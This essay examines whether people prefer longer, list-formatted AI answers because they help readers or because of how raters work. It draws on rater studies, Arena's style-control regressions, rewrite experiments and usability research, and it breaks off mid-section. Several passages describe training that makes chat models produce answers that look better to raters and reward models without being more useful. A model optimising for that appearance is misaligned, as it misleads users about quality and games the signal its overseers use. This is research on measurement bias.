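# Do people prefer formatted and longer AI answers because they help, or because of how the answers are rated?

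## How AI answers are rated, and what the three explanations predict

Companies that build AI chat systems rely heavily on human judgment to decide which answers are good. They show a person two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use the choices to rank existing systems and train new ones. People tend to pick the longer answer and the one with visible formatting, meaning lists, headers and bold text, which chat systems usually write in a simple markup language called Markdown.

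The reason people choose longer and formatted answers matters because AI systems are trained on those choices. If lists and extra detail help readers, this training makes the systems more useful. If people choose them because they are rushing through a rating job, or because a tidy answer looks more expert than it is, the same training produces answers that mostly just look better. Length and formatting also need to be considered separately, because a longer answer may contain more information or only padding, while a writer can turn a paragraph into a bulleted list without changing any facts.

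### A single comparison, and the people who make it

A rating task of this kind is called a pairwise comparison. For a typical paid version, take the one that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, set up on Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each of 300 people received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. A participant saw a prompt, which is the text a user has typed to the AI system, and below it two candidate answers in random left-right order. The participant chose the more helpful answer and then picked a reason from a short menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Prompt and answers together averaged 300 to 350 words, so anyone who read everything got through more than 3,000 words for the $3. (The researchers also blurred the text, so that participants had to uncover it with the mouse and left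 a record of what they read.)

Raters compare answers instead of marking each one out of ten because one person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons because they could not hold a large crowd to one grading standard. However, a comparison yields very little information. It shows which answer the rater preferred and sometimes how strongly, but there is usually no usable record of the reason.

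Raters differ a good deal from one project to the next, and some are crowd workers. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) took about 80% of its data from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers are paid by the task. The rest came from Upwork, a freelancing site where the company could more easily pay by the hour. The workers wrote their own messages to the AI and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic spot-checked their writing but did not filter them by the quality of their choices. It let them largely decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Anthropic still engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other jobs, according to the September 2026 system card (the document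 a developer publishes alongside a release) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model.

OpenAI used something closer to a standing team for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, chose them with a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they could guess wrong.

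Volunteers rate answers on Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and is now a company. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the official rankings. Arena instructs voters, in *How It Works*, to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

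Finally, developers collect choices inside their own products. Google occasionally shows side-by-side comparisons to people using AI Studio, its site for developers, according to its *feedback policies*. ChatGPT has interrupted conversations with the message "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." One user quoted this message in a forum post titled *Stupid Feature* and complained about having to choose between two nearly identical answers or two wrong ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that some companies train on such choices and others only use them to evaluate models.

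All of these people are raters, because they judge AI answers, but only some are end users, who asked the question because they wanted the answer. The ChatGPT user is both. A crowd worker who invents a question to fill a quota is only a rater. Arena's visitors are a mixture, since one may paste in a real problem from work and another may type a riddle to see which model gets it wrong.

### From choices to rankings and reward models

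The simplest summary of many comparisons is a win rate, the share in which people chose a given answer, model or kind of answer. Win rates alone make a poor league table, because a model that has met only weak opponents will have a flattering one. The usual remedy is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single number, its strength, and ties the odds of winning to the difference between two strengths:

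P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has strength 1.2 and B has 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so A should win about 60 comparisons in 100. Equal strengths give 50, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Only the difference matters, so adding five to both strengths changes nothing. In practice, the analyst starts with the recorded votes and finds the strengths that would have made them most probable.

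Published ratings often multiply this scale by a constant. Anthropic's 2022 paper used the 400-point convention from chess, in which one unit of strength equals about 174 points and the gap of 0.4 equals about 70. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models based on 9.2 million votes, with the leader at 1,527 and the runner-up at 1,520. If Arena's points follow the same convention, the leader would beat the runner-up about 51 times in 100. With margins this small, presentation could easily change the order at the top of the table. Arena offers a statistical adjustment called style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced to account for answer length and the number of headers, bold text and list items.

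Training uses the same formula, except that each answer now has its own strength. A developer cannot ask a person about every trial answer during training, so it first builds a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score in place of a human judgment. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The training procedure compares the reward model's two scores for each pair with the human choice. The penalty is about 0.51 (−ln 0.60) if the preferred answer scores 0.4 higher, and about 0.91 (−ln 0.40) if the rejected answer does. Training shifts the scores to reduce this penalty. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that earn high scores, with a separate penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

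This procedure does not record why raters choose one answer over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater was judging by. Suppose raters see the same facts once as a paragraph and once as a list, and choose the list 60 times in 100. The scores fit those choices best when the list scores about 0.4 higher than the paragraph. This difference is the same whether the raters found the list easier to follow, were in a hurry, or mistook neatness for expertise.

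### Three meanings of "helpful"

Asking raters for the more helpful answer doesn't establish that they chose it because it helped, since "helpful" has different meanings even in the instructions. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters that it meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". OpenAI's contractors were judging on behalf of a customer who wasn't present, and Arena's voters judge by their own needs.

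A larger ambiguity is what counts as helpfulness. It could mean what a rater picks, what a reader says helped, or the result on an outcome measure, which is a test of what the answer did for its reader, such as comprehension, a correct decision or a finished task. Suppose someone with a dripping tap asks an AI system how to fix it, and the system produces two answers. A rater whose own taps are fine picks the one with numbered steps. The person with the dripping tap reads an answer, tries the repair, and says afterwards that it helped. The outcome measure is whether the tap stops dripping.

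The three will often agree, but they don't have to. The rater may not know that step four is wrong. The reader may feel well informed but be mistaken, or may credit the answer for a repair that any answer would have produced. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned about the first of these gaps. The researchers had trained a model on hired raters' choices and then evaluated it with raters from the same source. They wrote that success on that test shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments, but not that those judgments "capture what we really care about".

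Outcome measures have limits too. A quiz given five minutes after reading shows little about what the reader will remember in a month, and nothing about whether they would have finished the text if they weren't being tested. A reader may also reasonably value an answer that takes half the time to use, even if it leaves them no better informed, which is a reason to count time spent as an outcome. Still, asking people again which answer they like cannot settle whether a popular format helps them.

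### What "rater fatigue" runs together

People who doubt that raters' choices reflect usefulness often blame rater fatigue. Working conditions are a reasonable concern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgments made under particular instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, so they are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are. But "rater fatigue" covers at least four different problems, which would affect the data differently and need different fixes.

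Fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy as a rating session goes on. If fatigue makes raters prefer lists, that preference should be weak on the first pair of the day, stronger on the eightieth, and weaker again after a rest. Time pressure is present from the start for a rater who has one minute per pair or is paid by the pair, and more time or hourly pay should relieve it.

Skimming means reading selected parts of a text and skipping the rest. Fatigue or time pressure may cause it, but so may habit or a sensible judgment that the rest is not worth the effort. De Langis and colleagues allow that a rater may reasonably decide after seeing a small part of the text, for instance when one answer is far too wordy. Satisficing, which has its own theory in survey research, means giving a response that is good enough to finish the task instead of the most accurate one. A rested rater with plenty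 of time may still satisfice because the choice has no consequences for them. Shorter shifts would do little to change that, but checking the work or giving raters a personal stake in the answer might help.

The four can also combine in unexpected ways. For example, a tired rater may read an entire answer and still judge it poorly, or an expert may skim it and judge it correctly.

### Three explanations and what they predict

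The most favorable explanation is that raters prefer formatted and longer answers because they are more helpful. A list shows where one step ends and the next begins, and a longer answer may cover a case the reader forgot to mention. On this account, raters notice these benefits, so their choices are evidence of usefulness, much as they and the developers assume.

A rival explanation is that the preference comes from the conditions of rating. Raters have to compare two long answers to a question they didn't ask, so they look for a quick way to choose, and they can see headers and length before they start reading. If so, the preference should shrink when raters are rested and have time and a reason to care.

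The remaining possibility is that even attentive people, both raters and end users, take length as a sign of thoroughness and structure as a sign of competence. These signs may well have been reliable when a person had to do the work of producing them. If they are now poor guides to AI answers, careful readers will keep making the same mistake and will sincerely report that the answer helped, so better working conditions for raters would not fix the problem.

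| Explanation | Rested raters | Hurried raters | End users | Outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format or length helps | Prefer it | Prefer it, perhaps more strongly if it saves them time | Prefer it | Readers do better |
| Rating conditions cause the choice | Little or no preference | Clear preference | Little preference, unless they are hurried too | No gain for readers who take their time |
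| Attentive people share a mistaken shortcut | Prefer it | Prefer it | Prefer it | No gain, or a loss |

Comparing rested with hurried raters tests whether rating conditions explain the preference. It can't separate real help from a shared shortcut, because those two explanations predict the same results in every column but the last. If careful raters or millions of end users also like lists, that would be evidence against the explanation based on rating conditions, but it wouldn't show whether lists help.

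More than one explanation can also be true at once, in proportions that differ between length and formatting and between kinds of question. If lists won 60 of 100 comparisons among hurried raters and 56 among rested ones, hurry would account for four of the ten points above an even split. The other six could come from real help, a shortcut that both groups use, or some of each. Even the four points would not clearly be an error, because many end users also read in a hurry, and a format that helps a hurried rater find the better answer sooner may do the same for them.

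## How strong the preference is when content is held constant

In *AlpacaFarm*, an early study that measured both preferences, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to compare answers from the chat models of the time. The workers picked the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. These rates correspond to differences in Bradley-Terry strength of about 0.49 for length and 0.80 for lists.

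The workers were not careless by the usual standards. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 people on Mechanical Turk, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid a median of $21 an hour. Even so, one worker's choice matched the majority verdict of three others only 66% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about two answers except which one had a list could have predicted the choice about as well as a fellow rater could. (This is only a rough comparison, since the two percentages may come from different sets of pairs.)

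But a raw win rate combines the effects of length and lists with the effects of everything that tends to come with them. In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for the five most common causes of stress. The project's starting model named work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence, while a version trained further on preference data wrote a numbered list and explained each cause. A rater who prefers the numbered answer may like the numbers, the length or the explanations. The answers were also short by present standards. Those from the starting model averaged 278 characters, or about fifty words, and a preference for 100 words over 50 is weak evidence that people would prefer 800 over 400.

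Length may also explain one of the project's odder results. Against a common reference model, ChatGPT had a win rate of 52.9% with crowd workers, lower than the 55.1% for a small model the researchers had trained. The researchers thought the likely reason was that they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related test with automatic judges and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the small model won 44%.

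### Where the preference for length weakens

In two later projects, the longer answer's win rate did not keep rising as the length gap between the two answers grew, which suggests that people do not simply like length.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons of Chinese-language answers from 29 professional raters with bachelor's degrees. The raters compared three answers per task, could look things up, and completed about 40 tasks in an eight-hour day, or roughly one every 12 minutes. They tended to choose the longer of two answers when the lengths differed moderately and the shorter when the difference was very large, but neither tendency was strong. The answers they chose were slightly shorter on average than the ones they rejected in the project's two test sets (438 characters against 454, and 437 against 446) and slightly longer in its human-labeled training set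 (440 against 433). The preference for longer answers was much clearer in a larger set that the researchers labeled automatically with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In that set, the preferred answers averaged 458 characters and the others 394.

These raters followed written guidelines and had to resolve disagreements with each other by those guidelines rather than by taste. Their near-indifference to length is therefore partly a result of training, and ordinary readers might have a stronger preference.

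The raters in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) were native speakers of ten Indian languages who work for Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalized communities. They judged answers on a smartphone, recorded a spoken reason for each choice, and earned 10 rupees for about five minutes' work. They slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the gap in length up to about 100 words, then weakened but did not reverse. At gaps of 40 to 100 words, an automatic judge based on GPT-4 picked the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people picked it slightly more often.

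Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models were weak in many of these languages. If so, raters marked those answers down for the gibberish rather than the length. The bend in both curves is good evidence that raters don't mechanically pick the longer answer. It is much weaker evidence about how they would treat a very long answer that stayed good throughout.

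### How Arena estimates the pull of style

Both curves come from answers that differ in accuracy, tone and much else besides length. Arena has far more votes, and its style control uses them to estimate how much length and formatting affect voters' choices after controlling for which models wrote the answers. LMSYS described the method in 2024.

The analyst begins by counting four things in each answer: tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and list items. For each count, the analyst takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

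(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

The measure divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, so it reflects relative length. If A has 600 tokens and B has 300, the result is 300/900, or 0.33. A difference of 20 tokens also gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

LMSYS then normalizes these values so that the four features share a scale. Its description does not define "normalize", but the standard procedure is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation. If the standard deviation for length were 0.33, for example, a value of 1 would mean that one answer is twice as long as the other. The percentages below assume this procedure.

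The normalized differences then go into the Bradley-Terry formula next to the models' strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ are the normalized differences in length, headers, lists and bold text, and c₁ to c₄ are their coefficients. The analyst estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together, and can separate their effects because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose Model A beats Model B in 70% of the comparisons where A's answer is longer than usual, and in 50% of the rest. The models' fixed strengths can't account for that difference, so it shows up in the coefficient for length.

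In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the estimate in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding the answers' tone and number of emoji as features. The table shows their coefficients next to those from 2024. The last column converts the 2025 coefficients into the chance of winning for an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature, when everything else in the formula is equal.

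| Feature | 2024, without length | 2024, with length | April 2025 | Chance of winning (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

Length clearly has the largest effect, with a coefficient about eight times that of headers, the strongest formatting feature in 2025. The 56% win rate for longer answers equals a lead of about 41 points on a chess-style rating scale, far more than the seven points that separated Arena's top two models. One standard deviation more headers adds about five points.

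The 2024 columns also show how much length and formatting overlap. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the regression omits length and 0.031 when it includes it. Answers with more list items tend to be longer, so a regression that omits length attributes some of the appeal of length to lists. The 69% that Dubois and colleagues found for lists is not adjusted for length, so it may be inflated for the same reason. Controlling for length can cause the opposite error and credit length with some of the appeal of lists, because adding list items also adds tokens, and no formula can cleanly separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together.

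The adjustment moved several models substantially in the 2024 rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two did not move. Other rankings now make similar corrections, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time to the controls.

### Why votes alone cannot show cause

None of this establishes that length or headers cause people to vote as they do, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Whatever led a model to write a long answer may also have led it to write a good one. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question. A model that works through the problem step by step writes more, and the working may also improve the answer. The coefficient for length would then include votes that people cast for better reasoning.

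The user's request can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues sorted answers by tone and found that very negative ones beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers think the figures reflect prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wanted an insult and one of the models answered too politely. The figures therefore don't show that voters enjoy hostility in general. The same problem applies to lists. Someone who asks for ten names for a cat wants a list, so a vote for the answer that has one reflects the request more than a preference for bullet points.

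The coefficient can also understate what extra length would do for a good answer, because a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, which associates length with failure. The direction of the overall error is therefore uncertain, but I read the examples as suggesting that the coefficient is not far too low, since longer answers so often contain more.

A ranking that corrects for style doesn't necessarily rank models by substance, because if headers help readers find what they need, a model that uses them well loses credit for doing so. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, but the 2025 analysis was still observational.

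### The same answer, rewritten

Rewritten pairs avoid most of these problems, because the researcher decides which version gets the list. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built 100 pairs for each of five features, including length and structure. For those two, they took single-sentence English questions from Arena's data. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of the feature, and then rewrote that version with less of it. People compared only the two rewrites. Rewriting tends to change things nobody asked for, such as polish and word choice, so comparing a rewrite with the original would have mixed those side effects with the effect of the feature being tested.

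The paper's sample pair for structure is close to ideal, because a sentence that names heart health, stronger bones and better mood as benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same three benefits. The sample pair for length changes more than the length. A plain ten-word sentence becomes a 41-word sentence that adds a few facts (thirty minutes a day, a mention of cortisol) and is much harder to read. Raters who reject a version like that may be objecting to the prose more than to the length, so the experiment tests wordiness in general and not only padding.

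In the appendix, the instruction for making the plain versions of the structure pairs is a copy of the one for removing flattery, and it doesn't mention structure. This is probably a printing error. If GPT-4o had received that instruction, both versions would most likely have kept their lists, and the raters would have seen little difference between them.

The rating conditions were unusually good for paid online work. The raters came from Prolific, had approval rates of at least 99%, and had passed the site's test for AI tasks. Each could do at most three comparisons per study, so fatigue is very unlikely to have affected the ratings. They earned $1 for about four minutes, had to justify every choice in writing, and were warned that the researchers would not accept careless work. However, the instructions also told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses".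 After reading that, raters comparing two answers that differed in little except formatting may well have given formatting more weight than they would in everyday use.

The majority of the three people judging each pair chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the study's four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. The models favored the version structured with lists 89.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human rate as equal to this, so people also chose the structured version about nine times in ten.

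Majority votes make a preference look stronger than it is, because a pair on which raters split two to one counts the same as a unanimous one. The study's agreement figures allow an estimate of the individual votes. Leaving aside ties and three-way splits, all three raters agreed on about 40 of 95 structure pairs and about 14 of 89 length pairs. If every dissenter voted for the other version, the structured version received between 70% and 77% of individual votes, and the longer one between 39% and 50%. Raters still clearly preferred lists, by a share close to the 69% from 2023. They disliked wordiness only mildly, but there is no sign that they favored it.

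The majority of raters chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, so their preference for lists did not come from a general tendency to reward anything that looks expert.

Another figure from the same study deserves less weight. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models, the label favored the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these labels human, but the data come from Skywork, a collection that pools several datasets, and the paper gives no count of how many labels came from people. Wen and colleagues observe that most resources for training and testing reward models rely on machine-made labels. The 65.5% is therefore better evidence of what reward models learn from than of what people like.

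The results for lists seem to conflict with Arena's, where one standard deviation more list items changes the chance of winning an even contest by only half a percentage point. The results differ partly because they measure different things. Turning a paragraph into a list is a bigger change than a typical difference in list items. A rewrite for "more structure" can also add headers and bold text, whereas Arena's formula gives lists, headers and bold text separate coefficients.

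The two answers in a rewritten pair have nearly the same content. On Arena, one answer may be wrong or may have missed the point of the question, which gives voters a better reason to choose than bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly note that isolating a feature may make it more noticeable. Formatting therefore seems likely to be a strong tiebreaker but a much weaker reason to pass over a better answer. Testing this properly would require pairs in which the answer with worse content has better formatting.

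### Length, or the information that comes with it

For length, the puzzle is that crowd workers in 2023 chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and yet careful raters did not want longer versions of the same answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They argue that length wins votes mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They treat the quality of an answer, as a rater sees it, as proportional to a sum:

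quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the rater will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is how unpredictable the answer remains to someone who already knows the question.

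If this is right, making an answer longer without adding information should not raise its win rate. Hu and colleagues tested this by repeating GPT-4's answers three times, which tripled their length but added no information. The tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly. The win rate rose when the researchers asked for more detail and fell when they asked for brevity. GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers in all of these tests, so the results show how an automatic judge behaves but not whether people behave the same way.

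The researchers also ran a smaller set of comparisons with people. The raters were 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry who know language models well. GPT-4 answered 805 prompts in three styles. One was concise, one was detailed, and one followed a longer instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical. The raters compared each answer with an ordinary GPT-4 answer, which averaged about 364 words, and with a GPT-4 answer from the same length band (0 to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000). The figures are the human win rates for each style.

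| Style of answer | Against an ordinary answer | Against an answer of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths of the answers removed slightly less than half of each style's gap from an even 50% split. Detailed answers started 11.6 points above 50% and moved 5.6 points closer to it. Concise answers started 39.2 points below and moved 18.8 points closer. The third style started 16.7 points away and moved 7.8 points closer.

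That half isn't necessarily the effect of length, nor the other half the effect of quality. The length bands are so wide that answers of 30 and 190 words count as similar in length. The reference answers in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so the concise answers may still have been much shorter than the answers they were compared with. Reference answers that GPT-4 wrote to different lengths also differ in content, so the comparison evens out information along with word count. It therefore can't show whether raters marked short answers down for having fewer words or less information.

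When Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 wrote the answers, the win rate of detailed answers again fell once lengths were similar, from 46.1% to 42.0% for Llama and from 45.5% to 40.0% for Qwen. The win rate of concise answers changed little, from 5.7% to 7.2% for Llama and from 9.2% to 8.6% for Qwen. These concise answers lost more than nine times in ten even to GPT-4 answers of similar length, so being shorter than the opposing answer was not the main reason they lost.

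The experiment also helps check statistical corrections like Arena's. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that supplied the prompts, publishes a "length-controlled" win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how a model would do if length played no part. For the detailed, relevant and logical answers, the estimate was 49.4%, or no advantage. But when the same automatic judge compared those answers with others of similar length, they won 57.8% of the time, close to the 58.9% that people gave them. The correction also overshot for concise answers, estimating 35.2% when the judge's length-matched figure was 28.4%. Some of this discrepancy may come from length differences that remained within the wide bands used for matching. Arena's formula is different and may not have the same problem, but the result is consistent with the concern that a regression on observed votes can remove the effect of quality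 along with that of length.

Information mass has its own weakness, because entropy measures variety rather than usefulness. A fact the reader didn't need may raise it as much as one they did. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 21% for answers under 200 words to 71% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for the longest band, even though entropy was still rising. They attribute the decline to falling desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. They may be right, but with human raters, impatience would explain a decline equally well, and the formula has no separate term for reading time.

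In one of their own examples, the prompt presents a tweet and asks whether it is offensive. GPT-4, as judge, favored an answer of more than 500 words about context, nuance and respectful dialogue, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one. The long answer contained more information by any measure of entropy, but the question called for little more than a yes or no.

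## The case that formatted and fuller answers help readers

Someone who asks whether a tweet is offensive may need only one word, but many readers come with a task and need one part of a longer text, without knowing in advance where it is. *Collecting, Writing, and Revising Content*, a 2004 guide for US government web writers, describes most users as wanting a specific fact or the answer to a specific question, and choosing what to read. Headers and lists help them choose by labeling the parts. In *Patient representatives' views on patient information in clinical cancer trials*, a member of a discussion group complained that with few headings "you have to read through all the text" to see whether any of it matters. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, many of the adults said that bullet points made information more "straightforward".

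The argument for longer, formatted answers is that the writer rarely knows exactly what each reader needs, and formatting lets readers skip the rest. Suppose that 50 extra words in an answer about dripping taps cover a kind of tap that one reader in ten owns. At 250 words a minute, they take 12 seconds to read. If the owners would otherwise lose five minutes each, the passage saves an average of 30 seconds per reader and is worth including. If only one reader in fifty has that tap, the average saving falls to 6 seconds, less than the time it takes to read the passage. A clear header would make the passage worth including even then, because people with other taps could skip it in a second or two.

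### One website in five versions

Much of the advice to write this way draws on a 1997 experiment by two website usability specialists, John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen, at the computer company Sun Microsystems. They wrote five versions of a website about Nebraska. The baseline version used the boastful style common in commercial writing, with phrases like "internationally recognized attractions". The table shows the gains over that baseline that Nielsen reported in *How Users Read on the Web* (1997).

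| Version | What changed from the baseline | Gain in usability score |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | About half the words | 58% |
| Scannable | Same text, with bulleted lists and other aids to skimming | 47% |
| Objective | Neutral language in place of boasts | 27% |
| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

Users did the same tasks with each version. They looked up facts, such as the date on which Nebraska became a state, and took a memory test, according to Wylie Communications' *Shorter webpages nearly 60% more usable* (2018). Nielsen lists four measures of performance: time, errors, memory, and site structure. The usability score combined performance with the users' satisfaction, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. In *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages*, a follow-up with pages from Sun's own website, the score was a geometric mean:

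score = (time × errors × memory × satisfaction)^(1/4)

Each term compares the new version with the old one, and higher is better. Doubling satisfaction alone would raise the score by 19%. If the Nebraska score worked in much the same way, satisfaction would have had to rise more than sixfold to produce the 58% gain by itself, so performance almost certainly improved too. But "58% better" doesn't mean that users worked 58% faster or remembered 58% more.

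The groups were also small. The full paper, *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, reports 81 participants across three studies, 11 of them in the first. Even if the other 70 had all taken part in the measurement, and each had used one version, each version would have had only 14 users. In groups that small, a gap like the one between 58% and 47% could easily come from chance.

The most useful comparison for formatting is between the baseline and the scannable version, because they contain the same text. It supports the view that lists help people find and remember facts, at least in inflated prose that they would rather not read. The benefit may be smaller when the text is already short. The combined version scored 2.24 times the baseline and the concise version 1.58 times, so adding lists and a neutral tone to the short text raised its score by about 42%. For the long text, multiplying their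 separate effects gives a gain of 87%.

On length, the experiment counts against fuller answers, because the version with half the words did better than the full one. Morkes and Nielsen also cut a different document by 54%, and users thought the shorter version was more complete. However, the concise Nebraska page omits the number of visitors to each attraction (355,000 for Fort Robinson State Park, for example), so anyone who wanted those numbers would have needed the baseline page. When both versions contain the answer, a lookup task favors the one with less text to search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that surplus words slow people down, but weak evidence about how much to tell a reader whose needs are hard to predict.

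### Where readers look

Morkes and Nielsen also found that 79% of their test users always skimmed a new web page, and only 16% read word by word. In *How Little Do Users Read?* (2008), Nielsen estimated from 45,237 page views that people have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page, and more likely about 20%. *Writing for the Web*, Nielsen's index of this research, reports that people spend 4.4 more seconds on a page for every additional 100 words. At 250 words a minute, they could read about 18 of those words in that time.

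These figures probably overstate how much people skim AI answers. *Writing for the Web* explains that website visitors are much less motivated than people who consult help documentation, because visitors can't know whether a site is relevant to their goals. Someone who has just asked an AI system a question has more reason to expect a relevant reply.

Formatting affects which words people see as well as how many. NN/g, the usability consultancy Nielsen co-founded, reported in 2006 that people often look at a web page in the shape of an F. They read across the top, then a shorter distance across a little further down, and then scan down the left edge. According to NN/g, this happens when the text has little or no formatting and the reader wants to be efficient and isn't interested enough to read every word. Readers then miss words toward the right only because of where they fall on the page,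 and on a phone different words fall there.

With headings, readers may instead read only the headings and skip the text below them, which NN/g calls the layer-cake pattern. This is an improvement only if the headings are informative. A person skimming an AI answer learns much more from "Replace the washer first" than from "Key considerations". NN/g therefore advises writers to start headings with the most informative words.

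The F pattern is open to some doubt. NN/g's research includes three eye-tracking studies over 13 years with more than 500 participants, according to Parent Center Hub, and a separate experiment in Russia, *An Eye-Tracking Study of Sketch Processing*, recorded the same pattern for a biography in plain text. But *Eye Tracking Studies*, from the web design analysis company EyeQuant, reports no such bias in the company's data. The case for formatting requires only that people skip text and notice headers, whether or not the skipping follows an F pattern.

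### Headings, memory and understanding

Psychologists have tested both whether people notice headings and whether headings help them understand what follows. Hyönä and Lorch (2004), in *Effects of topic headings on text processing*, tracked adults' eye movements as they read two texts on multiple topics, one with topic headings and one without. Headings made the sentences that introduced each topic easier to process, both on the first reading and when readers looked back. Readers also mentioned more of the topics in their summaries afterwards when the text had headings.

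A later review, Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley's *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* (2012), likewise concludes that headings improve memory for how a text is organized. It says, more vaguely, that they influence comprehension. Someone who remembers that a leaflet had a section on side effects can look them up if they kept the leaflet, but may not remember what the side effects are.

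How much a signal such as underlining helps also depends on the reader and the task. In *How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing*, Zhang, Hyönä and colleagues identified four reading styles among adults. Readers with one style spent ample time on topic sentences whether or not they were underlined, so they had less to gain from the underlining. In *Effects of task instructions and topic signalling on text processing* (2018), Zhang, Hyönä and colleagues reported that this style appeared when people had to summarize a text but not when they had to verify individual sentences.

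*A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (2020) reports that experiments on visual signals in learning materials have produced conflicting results, so pooled estimates are more informative than any single experiment. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Data for meta-analysis*, combined 27 studies with 2,464 participants. They found a correlation of 0.17 between signals and scores on tests of comprehension and transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a new problem. If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader with signals would outscore a random reader without them about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The benefit went mainly to people who knew little about the subject. This supports the case for formatting, since people often ask AI systems about subjects they don't know. However, the signals in these studies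 connected text with pictures, so the size of the effect is only a rough guide to how much headers help in a page of prose.

### Trials with tables, bullets and shorter texts

*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) reports a trial with 2,305 UK residents. Each person received a summary of the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the same facts in a small table or in prose. Everyone answered 12 questions with the summary still in view, such as how many out of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum.

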